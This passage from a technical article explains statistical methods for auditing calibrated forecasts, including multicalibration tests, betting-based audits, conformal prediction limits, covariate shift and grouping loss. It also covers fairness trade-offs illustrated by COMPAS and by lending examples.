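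The simulation repeats the search over all models and all cut-off points, so it accounts for the number of groups the auditor has implicitly examined. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% at any sample size, however poor the models are. Poor models only make the test less likely to find a real error. Trying several models reduces the guaranteed power only slightly, since their number affects it only through a logarithm. A cross-validated version, which uses every case in both parts in turn, is more powerful, but its guarantee against false alarms holds only in the limit of large samples.

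Feng and colleagues compared this version with four other tests in simulations. In one simulation, the model being checked was a logistic regression that wrongly assumed straight-line effects and was off by more than 7.5 points for a quarter of the population. The new test had the highest power in every setting. Tests that arranged cases only by their forecasts, such as the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a traditional check of risk models, had the lowest power because they could not separate people with the same forecast but different risks. The choice of residual model also mattered. Random forests, which average many decision trees, were poor at detecting errors in another random forest, because that forest had already used most of the signal that trees can extract. A smoother type of model found more of the remaining errors.

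They then trained a random forest on 250,000 patients of Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital to forecast death within one year, and audited it on samples of 4,000 to 8,000. The tolerance was 2.5 points, and only demographic variables could define the groups. For forecasts that were too low, the test's rejection rate over 40 repetitions reached 100%, more than five times that of the other methods. The test found little evidence of forecasts that were too high. Follow-up plots indicated that the model underestimated the risk for patients under 60 whose forecast exceeded 40%.

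These samples are far smaller than the 212,000 cases needed to measure every cell of 1% to within 5 points. The test needs fewer cases because it only has to find enough evidence of one error somewhere. If it doesn't find enough, forecasts for small groups may still have large errors.

### Allowing for noise in a single measure

Developers comparing two versions of a model need a measure of how miscalibrated each one is, as well as a pass-or-fail result. Guy and colleagues start from the Kuiper statistic, which requires no bins. For each group, they order the members by forecast and keep a running total of outcome minus forecast, divided by the number of members n. The statistic D is the highest value of this total minus the lowest, including the starting value of zero. It equals the largest net error over any range of forecasts.

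If the forecasts are perfect, the running total is a random walk that ends near zero, with standard deviation

σ = √(Σ p(1 − p))/n,

and D averages at most about 1.6σ. Guy and colleagues multiply each group's D by σ₀/σ, where σ₀ is the standard deviation for the whole population, and report the largest result. If the groups have similar forecasts, this weight is the square root of the group's share of the population. A group that makes up 1% of the population, with forecasts 10 points too low, therefore contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, ten times its contribution to the multicalibration error.

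A test of the measure used census data from 134,094 California households to forecast whether each had a tablet computer. A program generated up to 1,000 groups, each with at least ten members, by splitting the data at random on features such as county and number of vehicles. The table compares the forecasts before and after they were recalibrated by fitting a rising curve to the whole population.

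| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| D for the whole population | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Largest weighted D | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Largest unweighted D | 0.41 | 0.53 |

After recalibration, D for the whole population was slightly below the average for perfect forecasts, but the largest weighted value was still about six times σ₀. Perfect forecasts in 1,000 independent groups would typically produce a maximum of only about 3.8 times σ₀, so at least one group probably remained miscalibrated. The unweighted maximum rose even though the forecasts had improved. It came from small groups, where the unweighted value would average about 0.2 even for perfect forecasts. In 72 further comparisons on census and charity-donor data, the unweighted maximum was seldom more than a few times its average for perfect forecasts, and Guy and colleagues consider it useless.

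The weighting can hide large errors in small groups. If forecasts are 30 percentage points too low for a group that makes up 1% of the population, the group contributes only 0.03, so the error of 0.057 in the whole population would have hidden it before recalibration. Guy and colleagues accept this because developers usually fix large general errors before turning to small groups.

### Audits that can stop at any time

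An auditor who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every case and stops at the first significant result will eventually reject even a perfect forecaster. A betting test avoids this problem. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets at the forecaster's odds, never staking more than the current balance. If the forecasts are right, no betting strategy has an expected profit, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the balance ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The auditor can therefore check the balance after every case and reject the forecasts as soon as it reaches 20.

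Suppose the forecast for everyone in group A is 30% and the auditor suspects a rate of 40%. The auditor's money is multiplied by 0.4/0.3 after each event and by 0.6/0.7 after each case without one. If the forecast is right, the average factor is

0.3 × (0.4/0.3) + 0.7 × (0.6/0.7) = 1.

If the true rate is 40%, the money typically grows by about 2.3% per case and reaches 20 units after about 130 cases. After all 500 cases in group A, with 200 events, it would be about 80,000 units.

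*Bet on Features* (2026) extends such tests to quantile forecasts, such as the temperature that tomorrow has a 90% chance of staying below. The auditor can bet on a general error, an error related to one feature, or errors related to a list of features. If a bet on any one feature succeeds, the auditor can reject calibration with respect to the whole list.

Forecasts made several periods ahead are harder to audit in this way. If a forecaster predicts inflation a year ahead every quarter, three more forecasts follow before the first outcome is known. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that simply multiplying the returns on successive bets is then not a valid test. Applying a correction factor to each bet makes the test valid again but severely reduces its power.

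Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, used betting to test the accuracy of AI systems in subgroups. Their analysis of what a pass means also applies to calibration. Their auditor uses the results so far to choose the next case to examine, and tests two hypotheses. The first is that the system is accurate enough in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases, and the second is that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a fixed number of cases. Rejecting the first is evidence that some group fails, while rejecting the second means only that the system has passed this particular audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as that number grows, a pass shows that there are no failing groups, provided the strategy is certain to find one eventually if one exists.

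In the simulations, a system answered science questions, and its chemistry answers were deliberately made worse. Auditors with strategies fixed in advance often passed the system despite its failures in chemistry. An auditor who already knew that chemistry was the failing group could expose the problem with as few as 15 to 25 cases. Another audit examined a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the worst categories without access to the category labels.

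### Why measuring the error can be harder than learning

Detecting miscalibration is easier than measuring the multicalibration error over a list of groups too long to check one by one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* proved that, for some lists, measuring this error takes more computation than learning a new multicalibrated forecaster.

The amount of data needed is not what makes checking difficult. If a forecaster uses m forecast values and the list of groups has VC dimension d, about (d + m)/ε² cases are enough to estimate the error to within ε. With 100 forecast values, a dimension of 100 and an ε of 1%, that is 2 million cases, the same number as for learning by going through the groups. The true requirement may be smaller, since the best lower bound, √d/ε², is only 100,000.

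The search is hard because the auditor must find both the group and the signs of its gaps. The signs would be easy to estimate for a known group. If the signs were known instead, a group's calibration error would be a weighted sum, and software for fitting classifiers could look for the group that maximises it. A computer can try all 1,024 patterns of signs when there are 10 forecast values, but it cannot try every pattern when there are 100.

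The proof translates into an audit the problem MAX-CUT, which is to divide the points of a network into two sets so that as many links as possible run between them. Each point becomes a forecast value, and the sign of its gap indicates the point's set. Each link becomes three kinds of case, arranged so that the best group collects the links between the two sets. A fast way to estimate the error to within a small percentage would therefore give a fast, nearly optimal solution to MAX-CUT. Finding such a solution is NP-hard, so a fast estimate is unlikely to be possible, even for lists in which the best group for any one pattern of signs is quick to find.

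A learner avoids the problem because it chooses the forecasts itself. With 100 forecast values, at least one of the learning algorithm's fixed sign patterns captures a tenth or more of a group's error. By collecting more data, the learner can bring the totals for all these patterns below 0.1 points, which guarantees an error below 1 point. An auditor can calculate the same totals but cannot change the forecasts. Sampling error aside, if the largest total is 0.1 points, the error is at most 1 point, but if the largest total is 2 points, the error could be anywhere between 2 and 20 points.

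The swap multicalibration error is easy to compute because each forecast value has its own worst group, so the auditor can handle the signs one at a time. In this example, the auditor needs only 200 calls to the fitting software but about md/ε², or 100 million, cases. The swap error can also be much larger than the ordinary error. The paper constructs a forecaster with m values that is perfectly calibrated in the whole population but has a swap error of 25 points. With 100 values, its ordinary error is only 0.25 points, because each group on the list shows the miscalibration at a single forecast value.

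*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) studies forecasts that divide the probability among k categories. It proves that auditing and agnostic learning are equally hard for certain weighted measures of error, so a good learning algorithm provides a good audit. It also describes situations that no test can tell apart until some forecast repeats, which takes a number of cases that grows exponentially with k.

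Other researchers measure how far the forecasts would have to move to become calibrated. Suppose wet and dry days alternate, and a forecaster states 50.1% before every wet day and 49.9% before every dry one. The calibration error is about 50 points, but changing each forecast by 0.1 points would remove it. In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026) investigate which distances of this kind an auditor can estimate from samples when there are many groups. One of their measures is based on calibration in the intersections of groups. They also show that forecasts that no small change can improve on such distances are often already perfectly multicalibrated. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, Qiao proved in 2026 that computing the distance can be NP-hard even for a single population, and that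 about 1/ε³ cases are necessary and sufficient for the estimate from a sample to be accurate to within ε.

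## What data cannot show about individuals without assumptions

An audit compares forecasts with event rates in sets of many cases. No amount of outcome data can verify the probability for a single case unless the analyst assumes something about how cases resemble each other.

### Two worlds with the same data

Roth and colleagues describe two worlds in which the date is the only feature of a day. In the first, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the second, a fair coin was tossed for each date before the first day to decide whether it would rain, so the chance of rain is 100% on some dates and 0% on the others. An observer who has not seen the coin tosses cannot tell the worlds apart with any statistical test, because every possible weather record is equally likely in both. Any particular ten-day record, for example, has a probability of 1/1,024 in either world.

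Suppose that in one world an event has a 50% chance of happening each day, while in a second world a list of random coin tosses has fixed every day's outcome in advance. A forecast of 50% for every day is exactly right in the first world and 50 points off every day in the second, where the true probability is always 0% or 100%. Dawid's agreement theorem does not cover the perfect forecaster of the second world. The theorem applies only to forecasts that a computer program can produce, and, as Roth and colleagues note, almost certainly no program can produce an infinite list of random coin tosses.

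The two worlds would be easy to tell apart if each date could occur twice, because the two outcomes for a date would match only half the time in the first world and always in the second. But dates do not recur, and most detailed descriptions of people do not recur either.

### Descriptions that never repeat

With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible descriptions of a person, so a million records average less than one per description. If all descriptions are equally common, about 39% of them have no record and 37% have exactly one. Measuring the rate for every description to within 5 points would take 738 cases of each, or about 770 million records. With 50 such features, a million records would almost certainly contain no two people with the same description. Real features are correlated, which makes some descriptions common, but every added detail makes repeats rarer.

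Statistical models make up for missing data about individuals by treating similar people alike. Their forecasts may well be accurate, but the data cannot guarantee this without assumptions about the population.

### Prediction intervals and coverage

Statisticians have studied the same problem for prediction intervals, such as a doctor's statement that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. The coverage of an interval is the probability that it contains the outcome. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes marginal coverage, which averages over all patients, from conditional coverage, which must hold for every combination of features. If 5% of patients are under 25, a doctor who is always wrong about them and always right about the rest still achieves marginal coverage of 95%.

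The conformal method guarantees marginal coverage without assumptions about the shape of the data. In the simplest version, an analyst who wants 95% coverage proceeds as follows.

1. Fit any model to part of the data.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error for each of the remaining patients, say 99 of them.
3. Sort these errors and take the 95th smallest, q.
4. For a new patient, predict an interval from q below the model's prediction to q above it.

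If the new patient comes from the same population, that patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than q. A poor model makes the intervals wider but does not affect the guarantee.

Vovk, in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), and Lei and Wasserman, in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), showed that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every population. A method that did would have to give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every feature value that has zero probability of recurring. This is because the sample contains nobody with exactly the new patient's features, and without assumptions, the outcomes at that point could be completely different from those nearby. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) lists two exceptions, which are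 when the analyst knows or postulates the distribution that generates the data and when the feature value has a positive probability of recurring.

### Why a minimum group size does not help

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subset that makes up at least a share δ of the population. If δ is 10%, intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage satisfy this requirement trivially. Even if all the misses, 0.5% of cases, fall in a single subset containing a tenth of the population, the miss rate there is 0.5/10, or 5%.

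They proved that no method can do essentially better. Let α be the permitted miss rate, here 5%, and let L(c) be the shortest average length that achieves marginal coverage c when the population is known. If feature values never repeat, the expected length of the intervals is at least the smallest value, for k between 0 and 1, of

(1 − α)/(1 − kα) · L(1 − kαδ).

The trivial solution has k = 1. Methods with smaller k sometimes return an empty interval and compensate with wider intervals the rest of the time.

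Suppose every patient's change in blood pressure is normally distributed around a known average, with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. The minimum then occurs at k = 1, which gives the following bound.

| Where coverage must be 95% | Marginal coverage needed | Interval around the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| In the whole population | 95% | ±19.6 mmHg |
| In every subset of at least 10% | 99.5% | ±28.1 mmHg |
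| In every subset of at least 1% | 99.95% | ±34.8 mmHg |

In this population, intervals of ±19.6 mmHg already have 95% coverage in every subset, because the outcomes vary equally for everyone. The additional width, 43% in the second row, is needed only to guarantee the same coverage in less simple populations.

The proof uses a version of the two worlds, in which one world is the real population and the other is a very long list of patients drawn from it, each with a fixed outcome. A sample from the list looks just like a sample from the population, because it almost never contains the same patient twice. On the list, however, features determine outcomes, so features can define the subset of patients whose outcomes are in the most extreme tenth. The method must cover 95% of that subset. Because samples from the two worlds look the same, it must also cover 95% of the most extreme tenth of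 real outcomes. If all its misses fall among these extremes, it misses at most 0.5% of the whole population.

### Intervals for a probability

For a yes-or-no outcome, an analyst may want an interval for the event's probability, such as 25% to 35%. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, required only that the interval contain the true probability for 90% of new cases on average. If feature values never repeat, short intervals cannot guarantee even this. Barber proved that an interval with this guarantee in every population must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. Otherwise the guarantee would fail in a population where each person's outcome was settled in advance and every true probability was 0 or 1.

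If the true probability is t for everyone and the permitted miss rate is α, the average length must be at least

1 − α/(2t) when t is between α and 1/2, and t/(2α) when t is below α.

| True probability for everyone | Minimum average length, with α = 10% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90 points |
| 30% | 83 points |
| 10% | 50 points |
| 1% | 5 points |

None of these lengths depends on the number of cases. For a probability of 50%, one method that attains the minimum returns the interval "0% to 100%" nine times out of ten and an empty interval otherwise. Intervals can be shorter for rare events because an interval close to zero contains most of the outcomes. Barber also constructed a method whose intervals approach the minimum average length wherever the true probabilities can be learned from enough data, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

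### Calibrating scores that never repeat

Calibration requires less than this, but the problem returns if a model gives every case a different score. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, examined popular recalibration methods, including Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, and temperature scaling, which multiplies a neural network's log-odds by a constant. Because both methods keep different scores different, neither can guarantee calibration in every population, even with unlimited data. For a guarantee that holds with 90% probability, the permitted gap between forecast and event rate can never fall below 20 percentage points.

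These methods can still work well. Platt scaling does so if the true curve has roughly the assumed shape, but the guarantee then comes from that assumption.

Binning removes the obstacle. The analyst divides the scores into B bins, using data separate from those that will measure the event rates, and forecasts each bin's observed rate. With N cases in the smallest bin and an outcome variance of V there, Gupta and colleagues prove that all the forecasts are within

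√(2V · ln(3B/α)/N) + 3 · ln(3B/α)/N

of the true rates with probability at least 1 − α. For ten bins, 90% confidence and the largest possible variance of 1/4, this is about 7 points with 1,000 cases per bin and 2 points with 10,000. The price is resolution, because everyone in a bin receives the same forecast.

### Groups and reweightings chosen in advance

Prediction intervals can also have useful guarantees if the analyst requires coverage only in a chosen list of groups, rather than in every subset. If the groups do not overlap, the analyst can apply the conformal method to each separately. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues calculate an interval for each sufficiently large group that contains the patient and use the widest. This guarantees coverage in all the groups, but it can be slow to compute, and the intervals are useful only if the list is simple enough for the sample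 size. If the list can pick out every subset of almost any 2n + 2 patients, where n is the sample size, the trivial solution is again essentially the best possible under a slightly stronger form of the requirement.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid taking the widest interval. They let the threshold q depend on the patient's groups by adding up one fitted number for each group. The fit is a quantile regression, which seeks a threshold that 95% of errors stay below, and it includes the new patient with a trial outcome. The interval consists of the trial outcomes whose errors do not exceed the resulting threshold. Just as an ordinary regression with one coefficient per group makes the group averages right, this fit makes the share of errors below the threshold about 95% in every group. If the errors vary continuously, coverage in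 a group G is at least 95% and exceeds it by at most

(number of groups)/((n + 1) · P(G)).

With 20 groups, 10,000 cases and a smallest group of 5%, the excess over 95% is at most 4 points. With 1,000 cases the formula gives a limit of 40 points, which is uninformative because the excess can never be more than 5 points. A randomised version achieves exactly 95% at any sample size.

The method extends beyond groups because conditional coverage has an equivalent form:

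E[f(X) · (1{Y in the interval} − 0.95)] = 0, for every function f.

Here 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A non-negative function f weights the population. Weights of 1 inside a group and 0 outside give coverage in that group, while a bell-shaped f centred on age 40 gives coverage for people of about that age. No method can satisfy the equation for every f, but Gibbs and colleagues satisfy it exactly for all weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions. For richer classes they add a penalty that keeps the threshold from following every data point, since otherwise the interval would include every possible outcome. Coverage may then differ from 95%, but the method estimates the difference for each reweighting. In a simulation with two bell-shaped reweightings, the estimated coverage closely matched the observed coverage.

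The analyst still has to choose the class of functions. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that the right class is usually unknown and that the stronger guarantee can make prediction sets too large to be useful.

### Smoothness and repeated values

An analyst who assumes that event rates change gradually with the features can learn about one person from similar people. Weaker assumptions require more cases. In the rates Barber quotes, the error of a correctly specified logistic regression with d features and n cases shrinks like √(d/n). If the analyst assumes only that the event rate has no jumps or arbitrarily steep slopes, the error of a nearest-neighbour method shrinks like n^(−1/(2+d)). Ignoring constants, an error of 10 percentage points requires these numbers of cases:

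| Features | Correct logistic model | Gradual change only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 500 | 10 million |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 trillion |
| 20 | 2,000 | 10²² |

The weaker assumption requires too much data when there are more than a few features, unless the data vary in only a few directions. The stronger one requires much less data but may be false, which would make the stated margins wrong. The data cannot fully settle which assumption to trust, because the world of the long list is extremely uneven but produces the same samples as a smooth one.

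When several people share a description, the analyst can compare their outcomes directly. Among 10,000 people distributed uniformly at random over the 1,048,576 descriptions, about 48 pairs would share a description. If everyone's risk were 50%, about half of these pairs would have the same outcome, whereas if features determined outcomes, all of them would. The pairs are enough to distinguish these two cases, but they reveal almost nothing about any one description. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) studies the range between features that repeat often and features that never repeat. An analyst can always create repeats by recording less, as in the scale with nine categories of violence risk, but the guarantee then applies to the category as a whole.

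### Controlling most neighbourhoods

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, proposed a guarantee between marginal and conditional coverage that needs no smoothness. They consider neighbourhoods of similar cases, drawn at random from a distribution the analyst chooses, and keep the average of the neighbourhoods' squared miss rates at or below α². Squaring gives high miss rates more weight, so low miss rates in some neighbourhoods cannot fully offset very high ones in others.

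Estimating a squared miss rate requires two cases from the same neighbourhood, because the probability that both are misses is the square of the probability that one is. The analyst divides the data into pairs and draws a neighbourhood for each pair. In the simplest version, the analyst uses only pairs whose members both fall inside their neighbourhood. With α at 10%, the analyst widens the intervals until both members are misses in no more than about 1% of these pairs, after a small allowance for sampling error.

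Markov's inequality then limits the share of neighbourhoods with a miss rate of 20% or more to at most (0.1/0.2)² = 25%. Controlling only the average miss rate would give a limit of 50%, and controlling the average cubed miss rate, which takes three cases at a time, would give 12.5%. In Lee and Ren's experiments, the intervals were about as wide as ordinary conformal ones when those already performed well across the feature space. But the guarantee does not identify which neighbourhoods have high miss rates, and within any neighbourhood it averages over different people.

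### When the population changes

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same population as the data. The simplest way this assumption can fail is covariate shift, in which the mix of features changes but the distribution of outcomes for given features does not. If group A's share of the thousand cases with a forecast of 30% rises from 50% to 80%, the overall event rate becomes 36% and the 30% forecast is no longer calibrated. Forecasts of 40% in A and 20% in B remain calibrated, as long as the mix of people within each group stays the same.

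Conformal intervals have the same weakness. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) considers two subpopulations, one with much smaller errors than the other. If the low-error group is more common in the data than among new cases, the threshold q is too low. For instance, if coverage is 99% in one group and 91% in the other, average coverage is 95% when the groups are equal in size, but 91.8% when the second group makes up 90% of the population.

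If the analyst knows how the mix has changed, reweighting the old cases can correct for it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores marginal coverage by weighting each case by the frequency of its features in the new population divided by their frequency in the old one. Weighting makes the data less informative. If a group grows from 10% to 50% of the population, its members receive a weight of 5 and everyone else a weight of 0.56, and by the usual formula for effective sample size, 10,000 weighted cases carry about as much information as 3,600 unweighted ones. Weighting can also make coverage vary more from one set of old cases to another. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves that part of this loss of reliability comes from the shift itself, so a better method could not avoid it.

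Gupta and colleagues extend binning in the same way. If the weights are known and lie between L and U, their bound on the calibration error grows by a factor of (U/L)². For weights between 1/2 and 2 the factor is 16, so achieving the same bound takes 256 times as many cases. If the analyst has to estimate the weights, calibration is guaranteed only in the limit of large samples, and only if the estimates converge to the true weights. They call the problem hopeless when the weights are completely unknown and arbitrary.

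The other guarantees respond to covariate shift in different ways.

| Basis of the guarantee | Effect of a change in the mix of features |
|---|---|
| Groups that do not overlap | Holds if only the groups' shares change; can fail if the mix within a group changes |
| A class of reweightings | Holds for every change in the class; no guarantee outside it |
| Smoothness | Estimates remain valid but are imprecise where the old data are sparse |
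| Repeated feature values | Rates remain valid for values already observed; new values have no data |
| Average squared miss rate | Weakens as new cases concentrate in fewer neighbourhoods |

A list that contains women and people over 65 does not protect against an increase only in women over 65, because no sum of weights for the two groups applies to their intersection alone. The analyst has to add the intersection to the list. Under Lee and Ren's guarantee, if all new cases come from a share s of the neighbourhoods and nothing changes within them, the new cases' average miss rate is at most α/√s, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With α at 10% and s at a quarter, the bound is 20%, compared with 40% if the analyst had controlled only the overall average miss rate.

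*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) warns that methods for adapting intervals to individual features may lose even marginal coverage under covariate shift if they were designed for an unchanged population. To prevent this, it proposes multiplying the weights that focus on similar cases by the weights that correct for the shift.

Reweighting old cases does not help if the probability of an outcome given the features changes, for example because a new treatment halves the risk of every patient in group A. The correct forecast for A then falls from 40% to 20%, but the patients' features look the same as before, so only new outcomes can reveal the change.

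## What can be wrong when every checked group is calibrated

Suppose an auditor has unlimited data, the population does not change, and the forecasts are calibrated in every group on the auditor's list. People in the same group may still have very different risks, and the forecaster may have ignored information that would tell them apart. Decisions based on the forecasts may produce more errors in one group than in another, and the recorded outcome may not be the one that matters.

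### Different risks behind one forecast

The thousand cases with a forecast of 30% failed the check in groups A and B, where the event rates were 40% and 20%. But suppose the auditor checks calibration only within each of two hospitals, which both treat equal numbers of people from A and B. The event rate is 30% in both hospitals, so the forecasts pass, although each is 10 points away from the true rate for people with the same features.

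To measure this kind of error, let p be the forecast for a case, r the true rate for its features, and c the event rate among all cases with forecast p. Then

p − r = (p − c) + (c − r).

Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squares plus twice the product of the brackets. Within a level set, p and c are constants and r averages c, so the product averages zero. This leaves

E[(p − r)²] = E[(p − c)²] + E[(c − r)²].

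The first term is the calibration part, and the second is the grouping loss, the variance of the true rates among people with the same forecast.

| Forecast | Calibration part | Grouping loss | Squared distance from the true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for everyone | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 35% for everyone | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| 40% in A, 20% in B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Brier score adds a third term, the average of r(1 − r), which is 0.20 here. No forecaster who knows only these features can avoid it. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, point out that one cannot tell from a Brier score alone how much of it is avoidable. A model with a score of 0.15 may have perfect probabilities for an event that is hard to predict, or poor ones for an event that a better model could predict almost with certainty.

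Grouping loss does not always lead to bad decisions. At a treatment threshold of 35%, a forecast of 30% wrongly leaves group A untreated. But at a threshold of 50%, a hospital should treat nobody in A or B, and using the forecast leads to that decision.

### Estimating the grouping loss

Nobody can calculate the grouping loss directly, because the true rates are unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound by dividing each level set into regions of similar cases. In their illustration, a calibrated forecast of 70% covers two regions with event rates of 60% and 80%. If the regions are equal in size, the variance between their event rates is 0.01. Differences inside the regions can only add to this, so the grouping loss at that forecast is at least 0.01.

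To estimate grouping loss, a decision tree finds the regions in one half of the data, and the event rates come from the other half, so that the search does not exaggerate the differences between regions. Some differences still arise by chance. Suppose that 200 people have a forecast of 30%, and the two regions of 100 have 33 and 27 events. The raw variance between the regions is 0.0009, but the correction for sampling noise is about 0.0011, so the data give no evidence of grouping loss. Binning can also add variance that is not grouping loss. If forecasts are spread evenly between 50% and 100% and each equals the true probability, the grouping loss is zero, but merging them into one bin creates a variance of about 0.02. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate this variance from the calibration curve and subtract it.

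They applied the method to 15 neural networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. The forecast was each network's confidence that its chosen label was correct. On 30,000 images showing the objects as paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions, most networks had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not remove it. After recalibration, a network called ConvNeXt was still strongly overconfident about some kinds of image and underconfident about others. On ordinary photographs like those used in training, the method found little or no grouping loss. A language model that matched questions to topics had grouping loss on five topics absent from its training data, but the method detected none on the five topics in that data.

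An analyst can remedy this by treating each region with an unusual event rate as a new, finer group and correcting the forecasts there. But a lower bound of zero on the grouping loss does not prove that the forecasts are right for individuals. Perez-Lebel and colleagues would also like an upper bound, but if descriptions never repeat, the data cannot provide a useful one without assumptions. For example, a 50% forecast of rain has a grouping loss of zero in one of Roth and colleagues' two indistinguishable worlds and 0.25 in the other.

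### Information the forecaster leaves out

A forecaster can also create grouping loss on purpose. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that wants to refuse loans to Black applicants. Black and white applicants from the same district default at similar rates, but Black applicants tend to live in districts where the rate is high. Like the lender in Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' example, the bank uses only averages. It forecasts the district's average default rate for every applicant, ignoring income and credit history. These forecasts are calibrated in every district and for both races, yet the bank can use them to reject nearly all Black applicants. This is closely related to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans based on neighbourhood.

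Suppose that half of the applicants in one district have a 5% risk of default and half have a 35% risk, and that the bank lends to anyone with a forecast risk below 15%. With accurate forecasts for each applicant, the bank would lend to half of them, but if it used the district average of 20% for everyone, it would lend to none.

Ignoring information can also favour a group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes a group of defendants of whom 20% reoffend. Their prior arrests separate them into people with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. A court that detains everyone with a risk above 30% will detain the people at 40%. If the risk tool ignores prior arrests, everyone gets a forecast of 20% and the court detains nobody. The forecasts alone cannot show whether someone withheld information or never had it. The paper notes that there is no evidence that organisations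 deliberately withhold information in this way, but Corbett-Davies and Goel add that inexperienced designers can have the same effect by overlooking an important predictor.

Broad risk categories can hide unequal treatment too. In the following example, everyone in the "low" category gets a forecast of 10% and everyone in the "high" category gets 40%.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 100 people at 10% | 100 people at 30%, 100 at 50% |
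| Second group | 200 people at 0%, 100 at 30% | 100 people at 40% |

Both forecasts are calibrated in both groups, but a person with a true risk of 30% is in the high category in the first group and the low category in the second.

Accuracy scores can reveal missing information if someone builds a better model for comparison. In the district with risks of 5% and 35%, the bank's forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, while accurate forecasts would score 0.1375. Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting the forecasts separately for people with and without the event. In this district the two plots would be identical, a clear sign that the forecasts do not distinguish between applicants. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) also argues for studying how much information the forecasts contain about each group.

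To find out whether better forecasts were possible, the auditor needs the income and credit records that the bank ignored. The auditor can then check calibration within groups such as high earners in each district, as Dawid's information-based test allows.

### Unequal error rates

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Critics of the report replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. The developer, Northpointe, pointed out that reoffending rates were also similar across races when everyone rated high risk was grouped together.

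Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how these findings are connected. The argument uses three quantities for a tool that flags some people as high risk:

- precision, q: the share of flagged people who have the event;
- missed cases, m: the share of people with the event whom the tool does not flag;
- false-positive rate: the share of people without the event whom the tool flags.

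In a group of N people with base rate b, bN people have the event and the tool flags bN(1 − m) of them. They make up a share q of everyone flagged, so the tool also flags bN(1 − m)(1 − q)/q people without the event. Dividing by the (1 − b)N people who do not have the event gives

false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) · (1 − q)/q · (1 − m).

If two groups have the same precision and the same share of missed cases but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people, each with a precision of 60% and 40% of cases missed.

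| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the event | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, with the event | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, without the event | 200 | 120 |
| People without the event | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. If a score had the same precision for both groups and missed the same share of reoffenders in each, these base rates would make its false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the gap.

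Calibrated forecasts can differ in precision between groups, so this identity alone does not put calibration in conflict with equal error rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about the forecasts themselves. Its three conditions are calibration in each of two groups, the same average forecast in both groups for people with the event, and the same average in both groups for people without it. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the features predict every outcome perfectly.

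The proof is short. Let x be the average forecast for people without the event and y the average for people with it. Calibration makes a group's average forecast equal its base rate, so (1 − b)x + by = b, or

(1 − b)x = b(1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups but b is not, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. With the correct forecasts of 40% for group A and 20% for group B, for example, people who do not have the event receive a higher average forecast in A than in B. Forecasting 30% for everyone would make the averages equal but would not be calibrated in either group. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

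The theorem concerns average forecasts, so calibration can sometimes be compatible with equal error rates in yes-or-no decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) characterises exactly when this is possible. For example, suppose the forecasts are as follows, with exact calibration values and rounded percentages.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
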